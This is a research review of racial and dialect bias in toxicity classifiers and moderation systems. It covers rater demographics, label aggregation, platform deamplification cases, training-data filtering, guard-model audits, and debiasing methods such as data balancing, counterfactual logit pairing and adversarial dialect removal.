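In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found no sign that hiring more Black raters would make labels for AAE posts more accurate, as it should if white raters misjudge AAE because they don't speak it. They asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in AAE and five with ordinary swearing. White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts.

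Black raters found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white raters did, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. Raters' beliefs mattered far more. The researchers used a questionnaire that measures resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality, and raters who scored higher on it tended to find anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Questionnaire scores account for about 26 percent of the variation between raters, compared with roughly 1 percent for race.

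Even beliefs were only weakly related to ratings of AAE posts in this study. Scores on the same questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating the posts as racist, and none of the measured traits was significantly related to rating them as offensive.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rated each post. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and the raters' race again made no significant difference. Some of these posts contained slurs or swearing, so part of the effect may be a reaction to those words. Race is also only a rough guide to who speaks AAE, and the result might have been different with raters chosen for their knowledge of the dialect.

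Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and the researchers call this analysis a pilot.

### Raters' race and posts about race

The studies of AAE concern how people write, but for race terms the relevant questions are how raters label posts *about* a group and whether members of that group would label them differently.

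Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a study by researchers at Google and Jigsaw, compared three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments, a third of which they had selected for mentioning African Americans. For each attribute, the odds that the control pool applied the label, divided by the odds for the African American pool, were:

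| Attribute | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.99 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Identity attack | 0.94 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Insult | 1.07 | 1.05 to 1.09 |
| Threat | 0.71 | 0.68 to 0.75 |

The two pools of raters were about equally likely to call a comment toxic, but they often disagreed about which ones. On 12.4 percent of the comments, their average toxicity ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale, with each pool sometimes giving the higher rating. Some of this disagreement is chance, since two panels of five from the same pool would also differ. But 71 percent of the disputed comments mentioned an identity group, compared with about 50 percent of the comments where the averages matched.

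An average can hide disagreement between the rater pools, as two of the most disputed comments show. One remarked that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was Black and the victims were white. All five African American raters called it toxic, and nobody in the control pool did. The other complained that people would call a man who had shot two police officers mentally ill rather than a terrorist because he was white. The votes on this comment were reversed. Perspective scored the first comment 0.38 and the second 0.78, closer to the control pool's judgement both times.

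The recruitment process may have made the pools look more alike than the corresponding groups in the public are. Candidates had to match the researchers' answers on at least 75 percent of a set of test questions, and the recruitment company chose those who matched best. However, the researchers left out ambiguous questions about the groups in the study.

For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts, three from members of the group the post was about and three from outsiders. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5 percent of the posts. Outsiders tended to rate posts about Black people as more toxic than Black raters did, and posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did.

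The five commercial services tested in 2024 tended to over-flag text about Black people and to miss hate against Asian people. Training labels from people outside those groups would explain both errors, while a general tendency to score minorities' terms too high would explain only the first. The match between the two studies' results is suggestive, especially since both used text from ToxiGen, but the companies don't publish who labelled their training data.

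*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) analysed 501,540 ratings that 16,221 Americans gave to 102,463 comments. On the same comments, Black raters gave toxicity ratings 0.30 points higher than white raters on a scale from 0 to 4, while Asian raters gave ratings 0.02 points lower. Both Black and Asian raters wanted comments removed more often than white raters, but the paper is inconsistent about which group did so more. Its regression table puts the odds at about 1.6 times those for white raters among Black raters and 1.3 times among Asian raters, while its text ranks Asian raters above Black raters, at 39 percent against 35 percent.

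*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (Ostrowicki and Plisiecki, 2026) used 44,813 judgements of comments, all about people of colour, to test whether the same kinds of wording predicted high hate speech scores for white raters and for raters of colour. White raters gave slightly higher scores (standardised coefficient 0.028). Differences in how the two groups responded to wording explained 1.9 percent of the variation left after accounting for what they had in common. The study treated each judgement as independent, although the same people rated many comments, so its statistical tests probably overstate how certain these small differences are.

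Black raters were stricter than white raters in Chen and Lee's data and on plainly anti-Black posts, but more lenient than outsiders on the mixture of hateful and harmless posts in *ModelCitizens*. Black raters may be better at telling hostile posts about Black people from harmless ones, which would fit the two disputed news comments, but no study here tests this directly. If so, shifting white raters' scores by a fixed amount wouldn't correct the labels.

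### Five raters and one label

Most datasets reduce several people's judgements to one label. Suppose five people rate the comment about the killer's race. One rater, who is Black, calls it toxic, and the other four see nothing wrong. The majority label is "not toxic", the same as if all five had seen nothing wrong.

If the dissenting rater had simply made a mistake, discarding the vote would improve the label. But when the same group loses every time, the classifier learns the majority's view as if nobody disputed it. Suppose every Black rater finds a certain kind of comment toxic and nobody else does. With panels of five drawn at random, the share of such comments that get a "toxic" label depends on the pool:

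| Share of raters who are Black | Comments labelled toxic |
|---|---|
| 13% | 2% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |

In a pool of raters that matches the US population, which is about 13 percent African American, the others would outvote Black raters 98 percent of the time. So a harmless joke that only Black raters understand would almost always get a "toxic" label.

Perspective recorded the fraction of raters who called a comment toxic, which preserves some of the minority's judgement. If all the Black raters in a pool that is 13 percent Black called a comment toxic and no one else did, its label would be 0.13, instead of the 0 that a majority vote would give. But no site sets its threshold that low, so the comment would stay up.

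*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 that settled disagreements between raters by simple majority and nine that discarded disputed items. More than half did not report who the raters were, so nobody can check which groups were outvoted.

Chen and Lee simulated the effect on users by drawing teams of 20 moderators from their raters and letting one member's recorded judgement decide whether each comment stayed up. They then calculated how much this reduced the toxicity that each racial group perceived. With a pool that matched the US population and with three other realistic pools, Black users saw a reduction of 11 to 14 percent, the lowest of any racial group. When the majority vote of five moderators decided instead, Black users remained worse off than white users until about 60 percent of the moderators were Black.

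The method itself may produce part of this effect. Each comment had only about five ratings, so the toxicity score that represents "Black users" often came from one person, who could also be the simulated moderator. People usually want to remove what they find toxic, so a group would seem to benefit from having its own moderators even if groups didn't differ. Chen and Lee acknowledge the link between a person's toxicity rating and their decision to remove a comment. The majority rule reduces the problem, but it relies on a model's estimates of how people would have voted on comments they never saw.

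### Disagreement within groups

Replacing the majority of all raters with the majority of the targeted group can look like an easy solution. The objection is that members of a group also disagree with each other:

1. Members of the same racial group often give the same post different labels.
2. A single label for the group must therefore overrule some of its members.
3. Overruling them has the same flaw as overruling the group in a general vote.
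4. So matching raters to the targeted group doesn't produce one correct label.

The six Black annotators who judged posts with the n-word often disagreed, and Chance and colleagues warn that comparing insiders with outsiders treats everyone inside a group as if they thought alike. Agreement among all raters was also low in Chen and Lee's data, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14.

When raters often disagree, the label from a small panel depends on who happens to be on it. If 60 percent of Black Americans would call a post toxic, a majority of a random panel of five Black raters would still call it non-toxic about a third of the time.

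Knowing a person's group also does little to help predict that person's labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, built models to predict how individual raters would label toxic content. Adding the raters' demographic details did not significantly improve the predictions. The fallacy in the title is assuming that an individual thinks like the average member of their group.

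The mix of raters still matters. Averages can differ between groups even when individuals vary a lot, and a classifier trained on thousands of labels learns the averages. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) found that demographic details improved predictions for some datasets, mainly when the training examples were fairly clear and the test examples more disputed. Performance got worse when the researchers shuffled the details among raters, so the link between group and label was real.

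Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) found in *Are we chasing ghosts?* that opinion on some comments with only five or six raters stayed split however they grouped the raters. But race and gender consistently explained part of the disagreement across four datasets. They estimate that up to 20 raters per comment are enough for reliable results, while many datasets have three to five.

The objection therefore rules out one correct label per group, but it isn't a reason to go back to one label for everybody. Dataset makers could instead keep each rating with what they know about the rater. A classifier could then predict, for example, that 60 percent of Black readers and 20 percent of others would find a post toxic. Chen and Lee recommend a version of this called jury learning, in which a platform chooses the mix of people whose judgement the classifier should reproduce. Jury learning still needs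 enough raters from each group to estimate those percentages, and the platform has to defend its choice of jury.

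## Whether higher scores make some groups less visible

A biased toxicity score affects people only if a system acts on it. The system may delete a post, or it may take a milder step that the author never notices. One such step is deamplification, which reduces how many people see a post without removing it, for example by ranking it lower in a feed or leaving it out of recommendations.

| Outcome | What happens to the text | Who can notice |
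|---|---|---|
| Deamplification | It stays up, but fewer people see it | The author may see lower view counts without knowing why |
| Removal | The platform deletes it or disables the account | The author, who often gets a notice |
| Refusal | A chatbot declines to write it, or a filter blocks it before the user sees it | The user who asked for it |
| Exclusion from training data | A developer leaves it out of the text a model learns from | Almost nobody, except through the finished model's behaviour |

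The same biased classifier can cause all four, but evidence of one isn't evidence of another. For example, a platform that wrongly deletes many posts about Black people may rank the remaining ones fairly.

### What would have to be shown

To show that a platform systematically deamplifies posts about a group because of their toxicity scores, researchers need three things:

1. A score gap: acceptable posts about the group get higher scores than comparable posts about other groups.
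2. A rule: the platform limits a post's reach because of its score.
3. A measured loss of reach: posts about the group reach fewer people than they would without the rule.

If posts about one group get higher toxicity scores than posts about another, the gap reduces their reach only if the platform uses the scores to restrict or remove posts. Even then, the loss may be tiny. Low reach alone doesn't show that the scores caused it, because posts about different groups also differ in topic and audience.

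### What a gap of 0.05 can do

Suppose the scores of acceptable posts about two groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15. The mean is 0.30 for group A and 0.35 for group B. A threshold of 0.7 is 2.67 standard deviations above A's mean but only 2.33 above B's, so the classifier flags about 0.4 percent of posts about A and 1.0 percent of posts about B. The small gap in average scores makes flagging about 2.6 times as likely, and the ratio grows with the threshold:

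| Threshold | Posts about A flagged | Posts about B flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 15.9% | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.38% | 0.98% | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 0.012% | 3.9 |

The effect on total reach depends on the platform's rule. If the platform cuts the views of posts scoring above 0.7 by 80 percent, posts about A lose 0.3 percent of their views overall and posts about B lose 0.8 percent. Few readers would notice, although people whose posts are flagged lose most of the audience for those posts.

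A platform could instead use a sliding penalty, multiplying each post's views by 1 minus its score. Posts about A would then keep 70 percent of their views on average, and posts about B would keep 65 percent. Posts about B would therefore get 7 percent less reach than posts about A, even though no post had crossed a threshold.

Real toxicity scores often cluster near zero with a long tail of high values, so the ratios on an actual platform could be larger or smaller. Even if the platform revealed which posts it had flagged, researchers would need about 3,000 posts per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 0.38 and 0.98 percent.

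### Three platforms

The best-known cases each supply part of the evidence:

| Case | Score gap | Rule that acts on the score | Measured loss of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's account rules, 2019 | Not reported | Yes, but the rule disabled accounts | No, only a higher rate of disabled accounts in a test |
| TikTok's creator profiles, 2021 | Yes, as accepted and rejected phrases | Yes, but for profiles, not posts | No |
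| Ranking code from Twitter and X, 2023 to 2026 | Not reported | Yes for spam, unclear for toxicity | No |

#### Instagram

In mid-2019, Facebook researchers studied proposed rules for the system that automatically disabled Instagram accounts for bullying and other violations. They found that under these rules, US users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50 percent more likely to lose their accounts than those whose activity suggested they were white. NBC News reported this in 2020, based on accounts from two current employees and one former employee, and Slashdot's *Facebook Ignored Racial Bias Research, Employees Say* quotes that report.

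The employees said that managers told the researchers to stop this work and not to share the results with colleagues, according to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*. A Facebook vice president denied that the company had ignored the research. The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram’s Algorithm Banned Black Users* reports that Instagram adopted a modified version of the rules, which its researchers were not allowed to test, and that the company called the original method flawed. The 50 percent figure therefore applies to the proposed rules, and the final rules could have had a larger or smaller effect.

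This comparison of flag rates doesn't show whether the system made more mistakes about Black users or whether the two groups broke the rules equally often. It also grouped users by their race, not by the race terms they wrote. The pattern was different when researchers sorted Facebook's removals by target. The Press Herald article on the company's hate speech research cites an April 2020 document in which insults against white people and men made up roughly 90 percent of the "hate speech" subject to removal.

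Both findings could be true, because a system that strictly moderates hostile statements about white people may also penalise Black users who write angrily about racism, as Didi Delgado did. The published accounts don't test this explanation. In November 2021, Meta said it would look into whether its platforms treat users differently by race (MPR News, *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently*, 2021).

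#### TikTok

In July 2021, Ziggi Tyler, a Black creator with over 340,000 followers, filmed himself editing his profile on TikTok's Creator Marketplace, where brands look for people to sponsor. The site rejected "Black people", "Black success" and "I am a Black man" as inappropriate but accepted "Pro-white" and "supporting white supremacy", according to *TikTok's algorithm misreads creator's pro-Black profile as a threat* (Smith, 2021).

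Tyler then tested the filter by substituting other race terms. The site accepted "Asian lives matter", "Latino lives matter" and "Arab lives matter" but not "Black Lives Matter", and he concluded that the terms "Black" and "African American" were the problem (TheGrio's *TikTok algorithm stops user from posting about BLM in viral video* (2021) describes the videos). His comparison shows more directly than most evidence from a working platform that the filter treated race terms differently.

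TikTok apologised and said that its filter for phrases associated with hate speech had mistakenly ignored word order. This doesn't obviously explain why the site also rejected the single word "Black", unless the filter combined it with other words in the profile.

The filter blocked text in profiles that sponsors read, so creators could have lost work, but nothing in the case shows that TikTok limited the reach of their videos. In a statement published by Daily Dot, TikTok said Black Lives Matter content had over 27 billion views on the platform. That total doesn't rule out limits on reach, because it might have been higher without them.

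#### Twitter and X

Twitter published part of its recommendation code in 2023, with notes on two relevant models, pAbuse and pToxicity. pAbuse detected hate speech and other content that broke Twitter's rules, while pToxicity detected insults and similar content that the rules allowed. The rules gave Twitter no reason to remove tweets that were merely toxic, so limiting their reach would have been an obvious use for the pToxicity score. Twitter didn't state in the notes whether it did this, and it withheld other models and rules. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from a research centre at New York University, points out that the ranking code also lacked key parameters and model weights.

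X, as Twitter is now called, released the code for a new system in January 2026. The old one had relied on hand-written rules, while the new one uses a version of the Grok language model to predict what each user will do, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. In the May release, X (2026) gives the formula for a post's ranking score:

final score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × probability that the user takes it)

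Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The list of predicted actions contains no toxicity score. After ranking, a separate filter removes deleted posts, spam, violence and gore, among other things.

A ranking system like this could still reduce the reach of posts that name a race. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a report a weight of −50 (invented figures), and a user has a 5 percent chance of liking either of two posts. If the chance of a report is 0.01 percent for the first post and 0.05 percent for the second, the first gets a ranking score of 0.045 and the second 0.025. If some users tend to report posts about racism, the model can learn to rank such posts lower for them without scoring the posts for toxicity. Because the predictions differ for each user, a test from a single account could miss the effect.

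X also runs classifiers on posts and replies. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, Aras found that the May code scores each reply from 0 to 3 and gives posts a quality score, but omits the prompts that define these scores. The public code doesn't show how the live system uses the scores.

The blogger onyxdigital reports in *Demoted, but not labelled* that in August 2026 X released more of the code that affects visibility, along with a tool that shows people any labels that might limit the reach of their account or posts. One rule in the release acts on a classifier's output. When the system confirms that a reply is coordinated spam, it sets the reply's ranking score to zero and adds a safety label, according to onyxdigital's *Excluded to reduce gameability*. A similar rule for toxicity would be technically simple, but the spam rule doesn't show that X has one.

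*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists the scoring weights and families of safety rules among the published parts. The withheld parts include the prompts for Grok-based classifiers, some rule files and several severity cutoffs. Without the cutoffs, outsiders can't do the calculation in the example above, even if they measure a score gap themselves. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI likewise doubts that partial publication can settle arguments about whose reach X restricts.

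Hateful posts can also reach many people even if they are penalized. Amnesty International (2025) describes how false claims that a Muslim immigrant or asylum seeker had carried out an attack spread online in 2024, as did hateful narratives on X while mobs in the UK targeted Asian, Black and Muslim communities. In Twitter's 2023 notes, a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets, so a post that started an argument could gain more from the replies than it lost to a penalty.

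### How to measure lost reach

Users can rarely tell whether a post was deamplified or just interested few people. The Markup's *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (2024) therefore combined users' reports with data that Instagram receives from Meta's servers and the journalists' own experiments. "Shadowbanning" is a popular name for limiting someone's reach without telling them. The investigation examined dozens of accounts, including those of news organisations and Palestinian journalists in Gaza, but it wasn't designed to compare racial groups.

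A similar experiment on race terms could use matched accounts to post pairs such as "my Black neighbour fixed my bike" and "my white neighbour fixed my bike" at random times, and compare how many views each version gets. But readers may respond differently to the two versions, and a system that ranks posts by predicted likes and reports would then show one version to more people, even without any moderation rule.

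X's new tool could help separate these causes. If the "Black" version gets a limiting label more often, a rule is affecting the two versions differently. If neither version gets labels but one has fewer views, readers' behaviour is the more likely explanation, although an undisclosed rule could also be the cause. Such an experiment would probably need thousands of pairs, since views vary widely and flags on harmless posts are rare.

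### Filtering what models learn

Excluding text from training data can make a group less visible in what a language model writes. Two studies from 2021 measured this with models that are very old and small by current standards.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used Perspective to filter C4, a large collection of web pages. They trained one model on all the pages and others only on pages that scored below a threshold:

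| Highest score allowed | Share of pages kept |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.05 | 22% |

The researchers compared the models by their loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Filtering raised the loss on Wikipedia sentences about people of every ethnic background they tested, but least for European Americans. The increase was largest for Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted text about them best. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English (AAE) than on tweets in white-aligned English.

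Race terms alone don't easily explain the Hispanic result, because commercial services tested in 2024 tended to give Latinx terms low scores. The filter removed whole pages, so it could have discarded text about Hispanic people because of other content on the same page.

These thresholds were also much stricter than those in common use. Only 0.6 percent of C4's pages scored 0.5 or more, so *PerspectiveFilter*'s default threshold would have removed very little, and the higher thresholds in Perspective's documentation would have removed even less. The results are a reason for caution about heavy filtering, but they don't show that ordinary filtering does the same damage.

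A small increase in loss doesn't prove that a filter is harmless, however. Welbl and colleagues show that if a filter on a model's output accepts any given text with a probability of at least *ε*, it can't raise the loss by more than:

−ln(*ε*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the text. Suppose a filter blocks 99 percent of the texts a model writes about one group, so *ε* is 0.01. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most 0.046 per token. By comparison, the strictest training filter raised the per-token loss by 0.17 even on the least toxic pages. A filter can therefore block almost all text on a topic and barely change this measure.

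After the strongest interventions, human raters judged most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be false positives. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30 percent contained the word "gay". A developer who filtered harder in response to these scores would mostly have suppressed acceptable text.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested ways of steering GPT-2 away from toxic text. One method made the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, 2.1 times as high on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 times as high on tweets with minority identity terms. These terms included "gay" and "Muslim", so the second figure isn't specific to race.

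For dialect, Xu and colleagues compared tweets in AAE with white-aligned English versions of the same tweets, so differences in topic couldn't explain the result. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about 3 times as high on the AAE versions. This ratio grew to almost 400 as the researchers strengthened another detoxification method. Raters also found that the detoxified models' continuations of AAE prompts were less fluent and more likely to go off topic. Xu and colleagues attribute this to datasets in which identity terms and AAE are too often labelled toxic.

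### Blocking what models write

Researchers have since examined the filters that check a language model's output before the user sees it. A wrong flag at this stage can stop someone from getting a harmless story about their own community. The audit by Proebsting and colleagues, described earlier, found a surprising pattern for race.

The data consisted of 543,859 ordinary comments, tweets and short test sentences, and 23,722 texts closer to what people ask generative AI to write, mostly plots of films and television episodes. The plots were labelled by age rating, so flagging the plot of a film rated suitable for 13-year-olds counted as a mistake.

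On the traditional data, text about the less powerful group generally fared worse, except when the groups were racial. There, text about white people did as badly as text about non-white people or worse. The researchers also ran a regression on all the acceptable texts, which separates the effect of each group from text length and the other groups mentioned. Converted to odds ratios, the results for race were:

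| Service | Text about white people | Text about non-white people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with a moderation prompt | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama Guard | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 1.6 | 1.4 |

A ratio of 2 means the odds of a wrong flag are twice as high for text about the group. On the generative AI data alone, the services treated text about white and non-white people about equally. False positive rates were also much lower on this data, at 3 percent for OpenAI and 8 percent for Claude, compared with about 20 percent and 60 percent on the traditional data.

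The texts' topics may explain part of the pattern. The researchers read 50 of OpenAI's false positives from the traditional data, and 42 were about politics. Comments that mention white people are often about race relations, as noted earlier. For the generative AI data, 29 of the 50 they read were about violence, such as shootings in film plots.

The systems didn't share a single racial bias on template sentences, where politics can't explain the results because only the group term changed. Claude wrongly flagged sentences about white people at 5.2 times the dataset's average rate and those about non-white people at 0.8 times. Llama Guard's rates were 1.2 times the average for white people and 1.8 times for non-white people. OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged no sentences about either group.

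The category "non-white" also hides differences between groups. Judging by the sentence counts, it combines 13 terms in the templates, compared with two for white people. The average can look normal if a service scores "Black" too high and "Latino" too low, as several did in Hartmann and colleagues' audit. The television results for white people rest on only 41 texts, chosen partly by including shows set in Europe and excluding those about non-white people.

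The audit shows which text the filters flagged, but it doesn't show how many stories users lost. OpenAI did use its endpoint to filter ChatGPT's answers. By these results, that filter would have blocked more harmless text about race than other harmless text, without clearly disadvantaging non-white people as a whole. All five services have since changed their models or closed.

### Guard models in eleven languages

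Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested newer systems, including guard models from 2025. They used HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages to compare two kinds of mistake: flagging harmless statements that resemble hate, and missing hate that contains no slurs or swearing. Results for the two larger guard models, in percent, included:

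| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 | 9 | 61 | 1 |
| Mandarin | 23 | 24 | 61 | 6 |
| Arabic | 29 | 63 | 69 | 16 |
| Hindi in Roman letters | 20 | 77 | 57 | 40 |

The harmless statements include counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, so the models would flag a far smaller share of ordinary posts. Their developers also built them to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Even so, the five models were reliably worse than individual native speakers at telling harmless statements from harmful ones in 51 of the 55 combinations of model and language.

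The study compares languages rather than racial groups, but its statistical warning applies to both. If a system had the same true error rate of 10 percent for ten groups, and researchers tested 100 texts about each, the highest and lowest measured error rates would still differ by about 9 percentage points on average. Some rankings of groups may therefore reflect little more than chance.

Counting only wrongly flagged posts can also make poor moderation look fair. Qwen3Guard 8B flagged the smallest share of harmless statements in Hindi, but it also missed the most hate in that language. If a platform used it to limit the reach of flagged posts, most harmless posts in Hindi would keep their full reach, but so would most of the hateful ones.

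## What happens when a suspected cause is removed

If uneven training data or biased labels cause part of the gap between race terms, removing that cause should narrow the gap. When Dixon and colleagues rebalanced their training data, score gaps did narrow, at least for identity terms as a whole.

Other remedies are harder to interpret. A remedy can close the gap without removing any cause, or fail to close it because it removed only part of a cause. Readers can therefore conclude little from the size of the gap afterwards unless they know how the remedy works and whether the scores became more accurate.

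### Balancing the comments

Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, balanced their training data more thoroughly than Dixon and colleagues had. In their sample of Civil Comments, 14.9 percent of the comments that mentioned an identity were toxic, compared with 6.8 percent of the others. They repeated some comments, dropped others and added computer-written paraphrases of their own templates to build a new training set in which mentioning an identity did not predict toxicity. The new set had 50,000 toxic and 50,000 harmless comments that mentioned an identity, and the same numbers that did not.

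The results for their best classifier, a small neural network, were:

| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, comments with an identity | 3% | 11% |
| False positive rate, other comments | 1% | 6% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 3 | 1.8 |
| Difference between the two rates | 2 points | 5 points |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The smaller ratio isn't good evidence that the classifier relied less on identity terms, although Reichert and colleagues take it as a sign of less bias. With the new training set, the classifier wrongly flagged comments with an identity almost four times as often as before. Half of that set was toxic, compared with about 8 percent of the original, so the classifier flagged more comments of every kind. Lowering a threshold has the same effect, and it can shrink the ratio without changing any scores. In the earlier example of two groups whose average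 scores differ by 0.05, moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 cuts the ratio from 2.6 to 1.7.

The step-by-step tests are more informative because they changed one kind of comment at a time. Removing harmless comments that mentioned an identity moved the two false positive rates slightly apart, while removing harmless comments that didn't moved them slightly closer. Adding toxic comments that mentioned an identity brought the rates together until they met at 10,000 such comments, and adding more moved them apart. All three results are what one would expect if uneven data causes part of the gap.

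However, some of the gap remained in the fully balanced set, possibly because Reichert and colleagues balanced all identities together rather than each one separately. If most comments with "woman" were harmless and most with "black" were toxic, the set could be balanced overall while "black" still predicted toxicity.

They also compared their classifier with Perspective on 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mentioned an identity. Perspective flagged 10.3 percent of the tweets as toxic, and their classifier flagged 6.9 percent. They assumed that none of the tweets was toxic, so they treated every flag as a mistake. The tweets that only Perspective flagged included one about school discipline and Black girls. Their classifier's mistakes included flagging greetings for Ramadan. They didn't compare the two systems on tweets that mentioned no identity, so their classifier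 may simply flag fewer tweets of every kind.

### Swapping terms in the training data

A developer can copy each comment, replace its group term with another and keep the label, instead of looking for more harmless comments. In the earlier example, 600 of the 1,000 comments with term A were toxic, as were 200 of the 1,000 with term B. If every comment gets a copy with the other term, each term appears in 800 toxic comments and 1,200 harmless ones. A neutral sentence then scores 0.40 with either term, instead of 0.60 with A and 0.20 with B. This removes the gap, but it doubles the score for B and leaves both scores far above the 0.10 for a sentence with neither term.

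Garg and colleagues tried randomly swapping identity terms, using a list of 35. On short, acceptable comments, the average score gap fell only from 0.140 to 0.127, and on harmless template sentences it rose from 0.180 to 0.226. The score for "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.82, while the score for "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.11. With so many terms, a few random swaps dilute the skew in the original comments without removing it, so the small improvement is only weak evidence against the data explanation.

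Another method has a similar name but can teach a classifier the opposite lesson. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, studied posts that people had edited just enough to change the label. Turning "I hate immigrants" into "I hate Mondays" is an edit of this kind. A classifier trained on both versions can learn that the word "immigrants" makes a post hateful.

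They trained hate speech classifiers on original posts alone or on a roughly equal mixture of original and edited posts. They then tested them on HateCheck and on tweets with identity terms, from a collection about women and immigrants:

| Classifier and test | Harmless posts flagged, original data | Harmless posts flagged, mixture | Hateful posts missed, original data | Hateful posts missed, mixture |
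|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Logistic regression, tweets | 12% | 31% | 93% | 53% |
| BERT, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Logistic regression, HateCheck | 45% | 50% | 47% | 28% |

False positives rose in every case except BERT on HateCheck. Classifiers trained only on edits to identity words tended to have the most false positives. In the hate speech data, 55 percent of the edits instead changed words that express feelings, which may be how BERT learned to accept sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims".

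The study tested the data explanation in reverse by strengthening the link between identity words and hate, and false positives became more common. Part of the increase came from the new classifiers flagging more posts in general, and they also missed less hate. The study didn't report results for race terms separately.

### Penalising unequal scores

A developer can also leave the comments alone and change what the classifier tries to achieve during training. Ordinary training minimises a loss *J*, which measures how far the scores are from the labels. Garg and colleagues' method, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty for treating swapped sentences differently:

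total loss = sum over comments *x* of *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *λ* × sum over comments *x* of [average of |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)|]

Here *y* is the label, and *x*′ is the comment *x* with a different identity term. The score is *f*(*x*), *g*(*x*) is the same score as log odds, ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)), and *λ* is the weight of the penalty.

For the classifier that scored "Some people are gay" 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02, the log odds are 3.9 and −3.9. With *λ* at 1, the penalty for this pair is 7.8, twice the ordinary loss for giving a harmless comment a score of 0.98. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to give both sentences nearly the same score.

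The average gaps on short, acceptable comments were:

| Method | Terms used in training | Terms left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Swapped copies of comments | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| One placeholder for all terms | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Penalty, *λ* = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Penalty, *λ* = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The strong penalty almost eliminated the gap for the 35 listed terms but reduced it by only about a sixth for the others. So the classifier had mostly learned to treat the listed words alike, not that naming a group is harmless. A platform that applied the penalty to "Black" and "Asian" couldn't assume it would work for "Hmong".

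Overall accuracy barely changed, with an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. With the strong penalty, the share of harmless comments accepted varied less between terms, with the average difference falling from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points, but the share of toxic comments caught varied more, with the average difference rising from 8.2 to 11.2 points.

Garg and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where equal scores are usually right. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the classifier had come to represent the identity terms as near-synonyms.

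The penalty pushes the scores together whether the gap came from skewed data, biased labels or a real difference in meaning, so its success doesn't help identify the cause.

### Hiding the dialect

If classifiers score African American English (AAE) as more toxic because they detect the dialect, hiding the dialect from them should reduce the bias. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, tested this using the larger of the two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues had found to be biased.

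Their network had an encoder, which turns a tweet into numbers, and two classifiers that read those numbers. One predicted whether the tweet was normal, spam, abusive or hateful. The other, called the adversary, guessed its dialect. The researchers alternated between training the adversary to guess well and training the encoder to minimise:

*α* × (error in the tweet's label) + (1 − *α*) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 50:50)

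With *α* set at 0.05, hiding the dialect had far more weight than predicting the label correctly. A second method, gradient negation, trained all the components at once and adjusted the encoder in whichever direction made the adversary worse at detecting dialect.

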